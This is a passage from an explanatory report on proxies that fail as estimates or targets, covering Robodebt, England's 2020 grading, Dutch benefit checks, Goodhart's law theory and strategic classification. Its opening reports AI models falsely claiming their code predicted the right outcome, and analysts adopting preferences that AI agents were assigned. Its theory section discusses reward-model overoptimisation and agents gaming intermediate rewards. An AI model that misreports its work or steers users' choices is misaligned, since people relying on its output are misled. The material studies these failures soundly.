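The newer models evidently could solve the problem but often did not do so unprompted. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because the data come from a famous job-training study that economists have used for decades to teach and test these methods. In child welfare, the newer models gave 34 correct responses without guidance, 24 of them from Claude Opus 5.5.

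Many responses described the problem in prose but did not address it in the code. Among the newer models without guidance, this happened in 57 per cent of child-welfare responses, 40 per cent of health-care responses and 14 per cent of employment responses. In about two thirds of these cases, the response included a warning that its predictions did not show what would happen without the intervention. Such a response is arguably a fair answer to a vague request, and an analyst who reads the warning can ask for different code.

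The more dangerous responses said that the code predicted the right outcome when it did not. With the August models, 8 per cent of responses to requests with context contained a misleading claim, nearly always of this kind. With the newer models, 2 responses out of 1,350 did. An analyst may not catch such a mistake. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers randomly assigned preferences to AI agents about matters such as which outcome to measure. The expert analysts working with the agents went along with those preferences in 86 per cent of choices.

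Correct code also depends on assumptions that were seldom stated in the models' responses. When the request specified training only on untreated cases, 2 per cent of the correct responses from the August models and 21 per cent from the newer models included any assumption the method needs. In the health-care task, even a response that got all of this right would predict a patient's costs without the programme, and cost is still a poor proxy for need.

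## Official inquiries into failed government estimates

Official inquiries can demand documents and question officials, so they can find out who inside an organisation knew about an error in an estimate, who had warned them, and what happened to people who complained. Statistical studies can measure the size of the error but rarely show these things. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which investigated an Australian programme under which the government accused welfare recipients of owing it money, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

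Inquiries reveal little about how common such failures are, because governments usually order one after a failure has become a scandal. Errors that hurt few people, or people who never complained, seldom lead to an inquiry, and nobody counts the systems that work.

### Robodebt: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

People on Australian benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit falls as the earnings rise. The tax office records each person's yearly earnings. In 2015 the government began comparing the two to recover overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. A yearly total does not show when the money came in, so the system divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, a method known as income averaging. It then based debts on the difference between this average and the income people had reported, according to ANU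 Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

Take someone who earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Their yearly total is $26,000, so they appear to earn $1,000 in all 26. Suppose, in round figures, that a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. The person claims only when out of work, truthfully reports no income, and receives $600 each time. On an income of $1,000 they would have been entitled to only $200, so the system calculates a debt of

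$$13 \times (600 - 200) = 5{,}200$$

dollars, when they owe nothing.

The average is $1,000 too high in the fortnights without work and $1,000 too low in the others. These errors cancel out over the year but not in the benefit calculation, because people claim benefits when they earn little, which is when the average is too high. The calculation therefore errs systematically in the government's favour, even if the tax record is correct to the dollar.

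Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights without reporting any income, would have the same yearly total but would really owe $5,200. A mismatch was therefore a good reason to ask for payslips, but it could not show whether there was a debt. The government argued in its defence that it did ask, and that people could correct the figures. But this left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes five years or more later.

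Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. People without standard full-time hours, especially students, are unlikely to have stable earnings. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so a student who finishes a degree in November and starts a job in January earns wages for only half the year. Averaging spreads those wages across the whole year, including the months when the student was still studying.

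### What officials had heard, and what the scheme cost

The flaw was publicly known. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, though he told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that numerous tribunal decisions went against the method. Each decision settled one person's case, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

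Australia's Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Albanese quoted this verdict in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in her preface that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

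The Commission's evidence also increased victims' compensation. They had settled a class action for $112 million in 2021, before this evidence emerged, and their lawyers later reopened the case. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. The government has also refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts, and SBS News puts its total cost above $2.4 billion, roughly the sum of those debts and the two settlements.

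The compensation could have counted as income and reduced people's benefits. In September 2026 parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* to prevent this (OPAX, 2026). The government planned to pay the money before the end of the year, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The company that funded the class action has gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

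### England's 2020 grades: a school's record in place of an exam

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of covid. These included GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which most university applicants take at 18. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to estimate the grade each pupil would have got. It described and defended its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, published in August 2020, before the government withdrew the grades. The report is the regulator's account of its own work, not an independent inquiry.

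Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and a ranking of the pupils. At A level, 37.7 per cent of these grades were A or above, compared with 25.2 per cent of exam results in 2019. Across the whole scale, the teachers' grades were about half a grade higher per entry. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. This is an understandable way to judge one pupil, but it makes grades too high overall because some pupils have a bad day in a real exam.

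Ofqual worried that some schools had been more generous than others, which would penalise pupils with stricter teachers. It therefore used the teachers' grades only for small classes. For other classes, its model predicted what share of pupils would get each grade from the school's past results in the subject, adjusted if that year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Ofqual relied on the ranking because research had shown that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

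If the model predicts that 10 per cent of a class of 20 will get an A, the two top-ranked pupils get one and the third does not, even if the teacher thought all three deserved it and could barely separate them. The model awards exactly two As every time it makes this prediction. If each pupil independently had a 10 per cent chance of an A, a real exam would produce exactly two in only 29 per cent of years, and four or more in 13 per cent.

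Ofqual's tests showed that in GCSE English language, schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than they would have if the model had set the 2019 grades. Ofqual took this as a sign that the model would not widen gaps between groups of pupils. But smaller changes also mean that an unusually good class gets ordinary grades, which is another case of estimates shrinking towards an average.

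### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Chance matters more in a small class, where one exceptional pupil can double the share of top grades. Ofqual concluded that no statistical model could predict such classes reliably. It measured class size by a figure $n$ that combined this year's entry with past ones. Below 5, the teachers' grades stood. Above 15, only the model counted. In between, the share of pupils at each grade was a weighted average, in which the teachers' grades had the weight

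$$w = \frac{15 - n}{15 - 5}$$

If $n$ is 9, the weight on the teachers' grades is 0.6. If the teachers give an A to half the class and the model gives an A to a fifth, the final share of A grades is $0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 20 = 38$ per cent.

Because teachers' grades were generous, pupils in small classes gained. The table shows this effect in six A-level subjects. The last column compares the share of pupils who got an A or above with the share that Ofqual's statistical prediction implied.

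| Subject | Schools and colleges where teachers' grades stood | A or above, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72.4% | +19.7 points |
| German | 69.7% | +15.8 points |
| Music | 68.9% | +17.5 points |
| Mathematics | 9.1% | +0.4 points |
| Psychology | 8.3% | +0.5 points |
| Biology | 8.1% | +0.6 points |

Ofqual had expected such a gap. It considered lowering grades in large classes to hold the national average steady, but rejected the idea because pupils in those classes would then have done worse than the model predicted. It also tried narrower limits for small classes, which would have reduced grade inflation but meant applying the model to classes too small for it. These arguments are reasonable, but they left biology students at a disadvantage to Latin students, who kept their teachers' grades. Fee-paying schools tend to have smaller classes, so their pupils were more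 likely to benefit.

Strong pupils in large classes at schools with weak past results were the most likely to lose out. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade, the model would rarely award one there, however good the school's best pupil was. Weaker pupils at schools with strong past results could gain, because the model assigned good grades further down the ranking at those schools.

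### Ofqual's defence and the withdrawal

Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of A-level and AS-level grades were within one grade of the teacher's grade. This is a lenient standard, because an applicant can lose a university place over one grade. Ofqual used the same standard when it tested the model on 2019 results, and the model came within one grade for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Teachers had not submitted rankings in 2019, so the test could not include mistakes in their rankings. It also left out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject.

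The regulator also checked whether the model was less accurate for schools with more girls, poor pupils or pupils from ethnic minorities, and found only very small effects. In GCSE English language, for example, each additional percentage point of girls was associated with an underestimate of 0.08 points in the share of pupils who passed with a grade 4 or above. This is decent evidence that the model was not biased against whole groups. But the check compared school totals, which can be right even when the wrong pupils get the top grades.

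In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), Ofqual assured schools that it would base any adjustments on evidence. It had published a short film and a factsheet about the model, but held back the precise details until results day. Many pupils then learnt that they had lost a university place because of a grade that no examiner or teacher had given them, and they protested in the streets.

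On 17 August, four days after the A-level results, the government and Ofqual reversed course and awarded the teachers' grades (government page *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020*, 2020). They did so more because of a loss of public confidence than because of any new finding about the model's accuracy. Pupils whose calculated grade was higher than their teacher's kept it (FE News, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Because everyone received the higher of the two estimates, the final grades were even more generous than the teachers' grades.

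### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefit checks

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit towards childcare costs. The tax office pays it in advance and checks most claims later, so a mistake can leave a family with a large bill. From 2011 politicians pressed the office to pursue fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register for benefits and kept the money. The office then treated many innocent parents as fraudsters, and some had to repay thousands of euros.

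The country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the office had used nationality. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes a model that the office had used since 2013 to choose claims for inspection. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with them on several dozen features, such as the distance between the home and the nursery, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1.

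Staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores, about 100 a month according to one employee. They could not see why the model had picked a case. A check could delay the family's payments and usually required the parents to send in evidence.

One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, but never enough to trigger a check without other signs of risk. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. According to the records, the model used this feature from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the office says its use began in 2013.

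Nationality was a poor proxy for entitlement because the law does not require parents to be Dutch. Foreign parents must be lawfully resident, which can depend on registration with a Dutch municipality for EU citizens and on a valid permit for others. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the model could have used a feature that combined these facts. It ruled that using nationality was unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It also found the practice discriminatory because the office had treated foreigners worse than comparable applicants without an objective justification.

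### How staff searched by nationality

Staff also used nationality outside the model, when they looked for organised fraud. In 2014, after a tip-off, they requested data on all 6,047 Ghanaian citizens who had applied for the benefit since the start of 2013. Their own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse, and suggested that a link with location was more likely. In another case they requested data on 363 Bulgarian applicants. The regulator found these searches discriminatory too, and described them as extremely improper because each targeted a single nationality.

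The regulator did not find racial discrimination. Nationality is not the same as race, and the regulator could not establish that the office had intended to distinguish people by ethnic origin or could have foreseen doing so.

The investigation also shows how much findings depend on access to records. In 2017 the tax office told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks and held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities. Both statements were wrong, and the office corrected them only in April 2019. A researcher who had relied on the original statements would have ruled out the use of nationality that the regulator later proved. In 2013 staff had ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, but an employee had deleted the results, so even with its legal powers the regulator could not establish how often the counts took place or what staff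 did with them.

The office defended the model as a way to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments later. In a letter to parliament, the minister responsible for benefits apologised and accepted that foreigners had been more likely to face a manual check (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2020). She said officials had included nationality because of what earlier inspections had found.

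That explanation raises the problem of decision dependency. Suppose 10 per cent of applications from each group, Dutch and foreign parents, contain errors, but inspectors check half of the foreign parents' applications and only a fifth of the Dutch parents'. If every unchecked application counts as correct, the records will show errors in 5 per cent of foreign parents' applications and 2 per cent of Dutch parents'. It is unknown whether this happened, and the regulator could reach its verdict without settling the question.

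It also did not study what the selection meant for individual families. Other inquiries examined how the office treated parents once it suspected them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that the national ombudsman called the approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and that an advisory committee concluded that the office had deliberately crossed the limits of enforcement. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

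### How the three failures differ

Robodebt rested on the false assumption that dividing someone's yearly income by 26 gives what they earned in any given fortnight. Payslips and bank statements usually showed the true figures. The department could have checked a few hundred randomly chosen cases against these records to find out how often its method produced a false debt.

No such check was possible for England's grades, because the pupils never sat the exams. The problem there was that a group average was applied to individuals. A school's record can predict roughly how many pupils will get an A, but it has no information about how this year's best pupil compares with last year's. The teachers' rankings added only the order of the pupils, not how good each one was.

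In the Dutch case, a test of accuracy might well have favoured keeping nationality in the model. The tax office maintained that nationality had helped to predict incorrect applications until the middle of 2018. The regulator objected to the use of a protected characteristic without sufficient justification, and did not base its ruling on disproving the tax office's claim. A more accurate model would not have resolved that objection. Robodebt's formula left out nationality, but this did not make its debts correct.

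## Why a proxy can fail when it is optimised: the theory

Robodebt's yearly average was a bad proxy for fortnightly income from the start. Other proxies get worse when someone optimises them, as value-added scores did once schools began to teach to the test.

### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. Suppose spending has always risen and fallen with the money supply. If a central bank tries to restrain spending by limiting the money supply, banks and borrowers may find other ways to lend and borrow, and the old pattern disappears.

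The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social statistics, in versions going back to 1969. He argued that the more decisions depend on an indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. His example was school tests, which can be good indicators of achievement until raising scores becomes the purpose of teaching.

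Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means something people aim for, not the quantity a system should estimate. Most of the theoretical literature calls that quantity the "goal", which avoids the confusion.

Researchers studying organisations came to the subject separately. Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* gave examples such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A large bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can give the employer a better result.

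### Four ways the link can break

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal.

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for errors that happen to be favourable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are seldom the best.
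- Extremal: the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so the damage is worse than its highest readings suggest.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models that score other models' answers, mentions answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding an answer does not improve it.
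- Adversarial: people with aims of their own exploit the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional and extremal failures can happen when someone merely chooses among existing options. A causal failure requires someone to intervene, and an adversarial failure requires other people to react.

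### Proxy equals goal plus discrepancy

A simple model shows how much damage selection alone can do. Let $G$ be the goal, $M$ the proxy and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Suppose a company hires people by interview score. The candidates' true ability $G$ follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of 2, and the interview adds an independent discrepancy, also a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A candidate who scores 6 has an expected ability of

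$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = 6] = \frac{2}{2+1} \times 6 = 4$$

where the fraction is the reliability ratio. The other 2 points are luck. A candidate who scores 9 has an expected ability of 6, so three more points on the proxy bring two more on the goal.

If the company hires the top scorer out of 10 candidates, it can expect a score of about 2.7 and an ability of 1.8. If it hires the top scorer out of 1,000, the figures are 5.6 and 3.7. The gap between score and ability doubles, so the company will be more disappointed in its choice, but it also hires a much more able person. If it could see ability directly, it could expect to hire someone with an ability of about 4.6 from the same 1,000.

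The correlation between score and ability is 0.82 among all candidates, but only 0.32 among those who score above 6, about one in 3,800. Their scores lie close together, while luck varies as much as ever. The interview is therefore a poor guide to who is best within this group, but choosing the group was not a mistake, since its members have an average ability of 4.3. The company might still see the low correlation and wrongly conclude that the interview had stopped working.

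Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat, because one can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Both are right, because the correction gives a calibrated estimate of each candidate's ability but cannot recover the information that the interview missed. It can improve the ranking of the candidates only when some interviews are noisier than others. For example, if one candidate scores 6 in a full interview and another scores 9 in a hurried one with a noise variance of 4, the second candidate's expected ability is only $\frac{2}{6} \times 9 = 3$, and the company should hire the first.

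### Why the tails matter

Selection can do worse than this when large errors are common. Suppose 10,000 applicants have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the employer's records are correct except for ten misprints that each add 100 points to a random applicant's score. The top 1,000 scorers have an average ability of about 9.5, as do the top 100. The top ten are the applicants with misprinted scores, and their average ability is about 5, no better than a random draw.

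Errors less crude than misprints can also cause this. If the goal $G$ lies between 0 and 1, the best possible candidate ($G = 1$) scores above a cut-off $m$ when its discrepancy is more than $m - 1$, and the worst ($G = 0$) does so when its discrepancy is more than $m$. The table shows how many times more likely the best candidate is to pass than the worst.

| Distribution of the discrepancy | Cut-off of 2 | Cut-off of 5 | Cut-off of 10 |
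|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 110 | 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding $x$ proportional to $1/x^3$ | 8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

If the discrepancy between score and ability follows a bell curve, large discrepancies are so rare that raising the cut-off separates good candidates from bad ones more sharply. If it follows an exponential distribution, raising the cut-off does not change how well it separates them. If it follows a power law, someone lucky enough to score 10 would probably have scored about the same whatever their ability, so a high cut-off selects for luck.

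*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results that fit this pattern. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponential, the expected goal rises as selection gets stronger, then levels off. It levels off at 0.66 for the exponential distribution in the table and would level off at 0.9 if the mean discrepancy were 0.1. When the discrepancy follows a power law, the expected goal rises and then falls back to 0.5, its average without selection.

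When both the goal and the discrepancy follow bell curves, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers falls to zero extremely slowly. If the discrepancy has a tenth of the goal's spread, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that the proxy remains informative until selection keeps only about one candidate in $5 \times 10^{21}$. When both follow power laws, selection works very well if extreme goal values are more common than extreme discrepancies, but backfires if extreme discrepancies are much more common.

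El-Mhamdi and Hoang also warn that, even when proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. This limit seems too strict even for their own power-law example. Their formula uses a standard deviation of 1 for the goal, but a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, which lowers the limit to about 4 per cent.

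### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

So far the discrepancy has been unrelated to the goal. Outcomes can be much worse when the two are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting harder on the proxy lowers the expected goal without limit, even though the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens because the discrepancy has the thickest tails among the worst options. Investment funds might behave like this if honest funds report their returns with small errors and a few fraudulent funds report extremely high returns. An investor who picked the fund with the highest reported return would then usually pick a fraudulent one.

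El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users come to like whatever it shows them. The proxy was the satisfaction that users would report if their tastes changed slowly, but their tastes changed quickly. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored about 56,500 on the goal, while the version with the highest proxy scored 986. They describe the simulation as suggestive, not as evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing the version with the highest proxy can give a poor result even when proxy and goal are highly correlated overall.

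Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and define four outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation among top scorers | Expected goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays short of its maximum |
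| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The company's interviews are a benign case, and the power-law discrepancy with a bounded goal is a weak one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use different labels in their earlier paper, where "weak" covers any case in which the correlation falls to about zero, including the bell curves, and "strong" means that the correlation turns negative, as it does with the power law.

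If goal and discrepancy follow bell curves and have a covariance of $c$, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for a high cut-off $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + 2c}\; m$$

With the company's figures, the fraction is 0.67 when $c = 0$, 0.63 when $c = 0.5$ and 0.75 when $c = -0.5$. The fraction's numerator is the covariance between goal and proxy, so in this setting selection lowers the goal only if high scores were associated with low ability before selection.

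Majka and El-Mhamdi demonstrate the strong outcome for one specific dependence, in which the goal follows an exponential distribution and the worst options tend to have the largest discrepancies. Selection then drives the expected goal towards zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is thinner, the reverse of what one would expect from the independent cases. That result belongs to the formula they chose and is not a general rule about tails. (The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of $\xi$. It first writes $G = M + \xi$, then derives its results from $M = G + \xi$.)

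Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. A training objective leaves out many aspects of human preferences, so the discrepancy can become large in many ways. Because nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, they conclude that developers should limit how far they optimise. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular distributions and that nobody can know the tails for a real system. Not knowing the tails is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that harmful over-optimisation is likely.

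### Goals that the proxy leaves out

Some proxies measure part of the goal accurately and omit the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these amounts can total at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus quality.

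Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no amount can fall below zero. The system might then pass through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first everyone gains, because the site had been neglecting revenue and quality. Later, the system can raise the proxy further only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, and it continues until both are gone. This can happen even if the figures for revenue and quality are exactly right, so it is not measurement error in the usual sense.

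Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. Gains in some attributes must not be able to make up for unlimited losses in others, and an omitted attribute must have enough room to fall. The second condition fails in the table because the floor of zero keeps the total from dropping below 14.1. In practice, a legal minimum or a safety standard can provide such a floor.

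They also analyse two remedies. The designers can make the system keep the omitted attributes close to their current levels, or they can revise the proxy regularly in light of what has happened. Both require someone to notice what is missing, although it is easier to notice that well-being has collapsed than to quantify well-being beforehand.

A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate stage on the way to its goal. In its main example, the agent can stay at the intermediate stage and get an average of a twentieth of the final reward per step. Reaching the goal gives the full reward, but the agent then gets no reward for a long period. If that period lasted 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal would yield about a thousandth of the final reward per step, so the agent would score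 higher on the proxy by never reaching the goal.

### People who respond to being scored

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which the decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if they would gain more from being accepted than they give up to make the change.

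Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and any family will buy up to 30 books to win a place. With a cut-off of 50, every family that owns 20 or more gets in. The school can restore its accuracy by raising the cut-off to 80, which only families with at least 50 books can reach. But a family with 50 books must now buy 30 it doesn't need, or its child loses a place that the school meant them to have. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this cost to qualified people the social burden, and examines how it grows as institutions make their rules harder to game.

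Hardt and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule of this kind from examples when the cost of a change has a simple form, as with books at a fixed price. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can come close to the best rule for every form of cost. The school's solution also works only if all families are willing to buy the same number of books. If rich families will buy 60 and poor ones only 10, a school with a cut-off of 80 admits a rich family that started with 20 and rejects a poor one that started with 60. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reviews research on such differences, including how much people know about the rule.

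Decision-makers often give gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues reply that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Podimata describes research in which openness sometimes reduces errors, because the decision-maker can predict exactly how people will react to a rule they know. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that secrecy can also protect an organisation from scrutiny of a bad proxy, so regulators should not take its word that disclosure would lead to gaming. They propose that large differences in error rates between groups should count in favour of disclosure, since an organisation can publish its error rates without revealing how to game the rule.

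### Gaming and real improvement

Some ways of raising a score also improve the quality it is meant to measure. Podimata contrasts opening extra credit accounts to improve a credit score with paying off debts, which also makes people more creditworthy.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use cause and effect to distinguish improvement from gaming. Suppose a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. Their skill improves if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. The company's hiring data could show the same correlation in both cases. Miller and colleagues measure improvement across a population as the average change in the goal, here programming skill, caused by people's responses. They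 count a rule as encouraging gaming if that change is zero or negative.

Finding rules that encourage improvement is provably at least as hard as working out which features cause the goal. A good predictive model is therefore not enough to find such rules, because a model can predict well from correlation alone.

Using only features that cause the goal is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a proxy safe to optimise. Exam marks do not cause knowledge, yet if copying is difficult and studying is the easiest way to a higher mark, rewarding marks will lead pupils to learn more. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind, in which changing the proxy and a cause of the goal together is easier than changing the proxy alone. They connect it to Holmström and Milgrom's work on tasks that complement each other. The same exam could encourage gaming where copying is easy, so a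 proxy's effect also depends on the options people have.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, even when nobody is trying to influence the score. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are likely to default, which makes them more likely to default.

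Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 10 per cent plus half of whatever risk the bank predicts. If the bank predicts a risk of 10 per cent, 15 per cent of such borrowers default. The bank retrains its model and predicts 15 per cent, and 17.5 per cent default. The predictions keep rising, by less each time, and settle at 20 per cent, where they match the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining no longer changes it.

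The stable model is perfectly calibrated on default, but half of the defaults it predicts happen because of the prediction. A model that predicted no risk would have smaller errors. If the bank used it to set interest rates, only 10 per cent of borrowers would default, and the mean squared error would be 0.10 instead of 0.16. A test on past records would not reveal this, because those borrowers paid interest rates based on an earlier model's predictions.

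Perdomo and colleagues prove that predictions settle under repeated retraining if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, and if the measure of error has a suitably curved shape. In the bank's case, if each extra point of predicted risk added more than a point of real risk, predictions would rise until they hit 100 per cent. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar results for several models that retrain at the same time and for generative models that learn from their own output. Predictions can still settle at a level that is bad for both the borrowers and the bank.

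### When optimising a proxy helps

Strathern's sentence does not always hold. The company that interviewed 1,000 candidates optimised an imperfect measure and so hired a better person than it would have found among 10.

When someone only chooses among existing options, a proxy that correlates positively with the goal will usually help if extreme gaps between the two are rarer than extreme goal values and are not concentrated among the worst options. The options that score highest on the proxy must also lie within the range where it is known to work. When a choice shifts resources, as on the recommendation site, the proxy must include anything the choice could damage, unless that is protected in some other way. When people can react to the measure, the easiest way for them to raise it must also raise the goal.

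Even when one of these conditions fails, moderate optimisation can be useful. The employer with the misprinted records did very well with the top 1,000 applicants, and the recommendation site improved until the middle stage. Knowing when to stop is the practical difficulty, and it requires at least a few measurements of the goal itself, which are most informative at the top of the proxy's range. If the employer tested the ability of the ten highest scorers, it would discover the misprints at once, but if it tested ten random applicants, it would miss them 99 times out of 100.

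## Experiments and field data on optimised proxies

Optimising a proxy can do damage in two ways. The proxy can rise while the target stays the same, which makes the proxy a worse guide, or the target itself can fall. A fall is harder to demonstrate because it requires measuring the target during optimisation. Most of the evidence from real programmes shows a widening gap between proxy and target, and the clearest evidence of a fall comes from experiments on AI systems.

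### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia began to score households for poverty to direct subsidised health insurance and other benefits to the people who needed them most. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling, income and family members. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Families in cities qualified for the insurance if they scored 47 or lower.

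*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analyses the records of about 18 million city residents, collected between 1994 and 2003 to calculate poverty scores. Municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to them in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the records contain far more people just below the eligibility cutoff of 47 than just above it, and the difference grew over the following years.

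A real change in poverty could not easily produce a jump at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover applied the formula to answers from household surveys that the national statistics and planning agencies ran in 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained a benefit by answering in a particular way. The resulting scores showed no jump at the cut-off.

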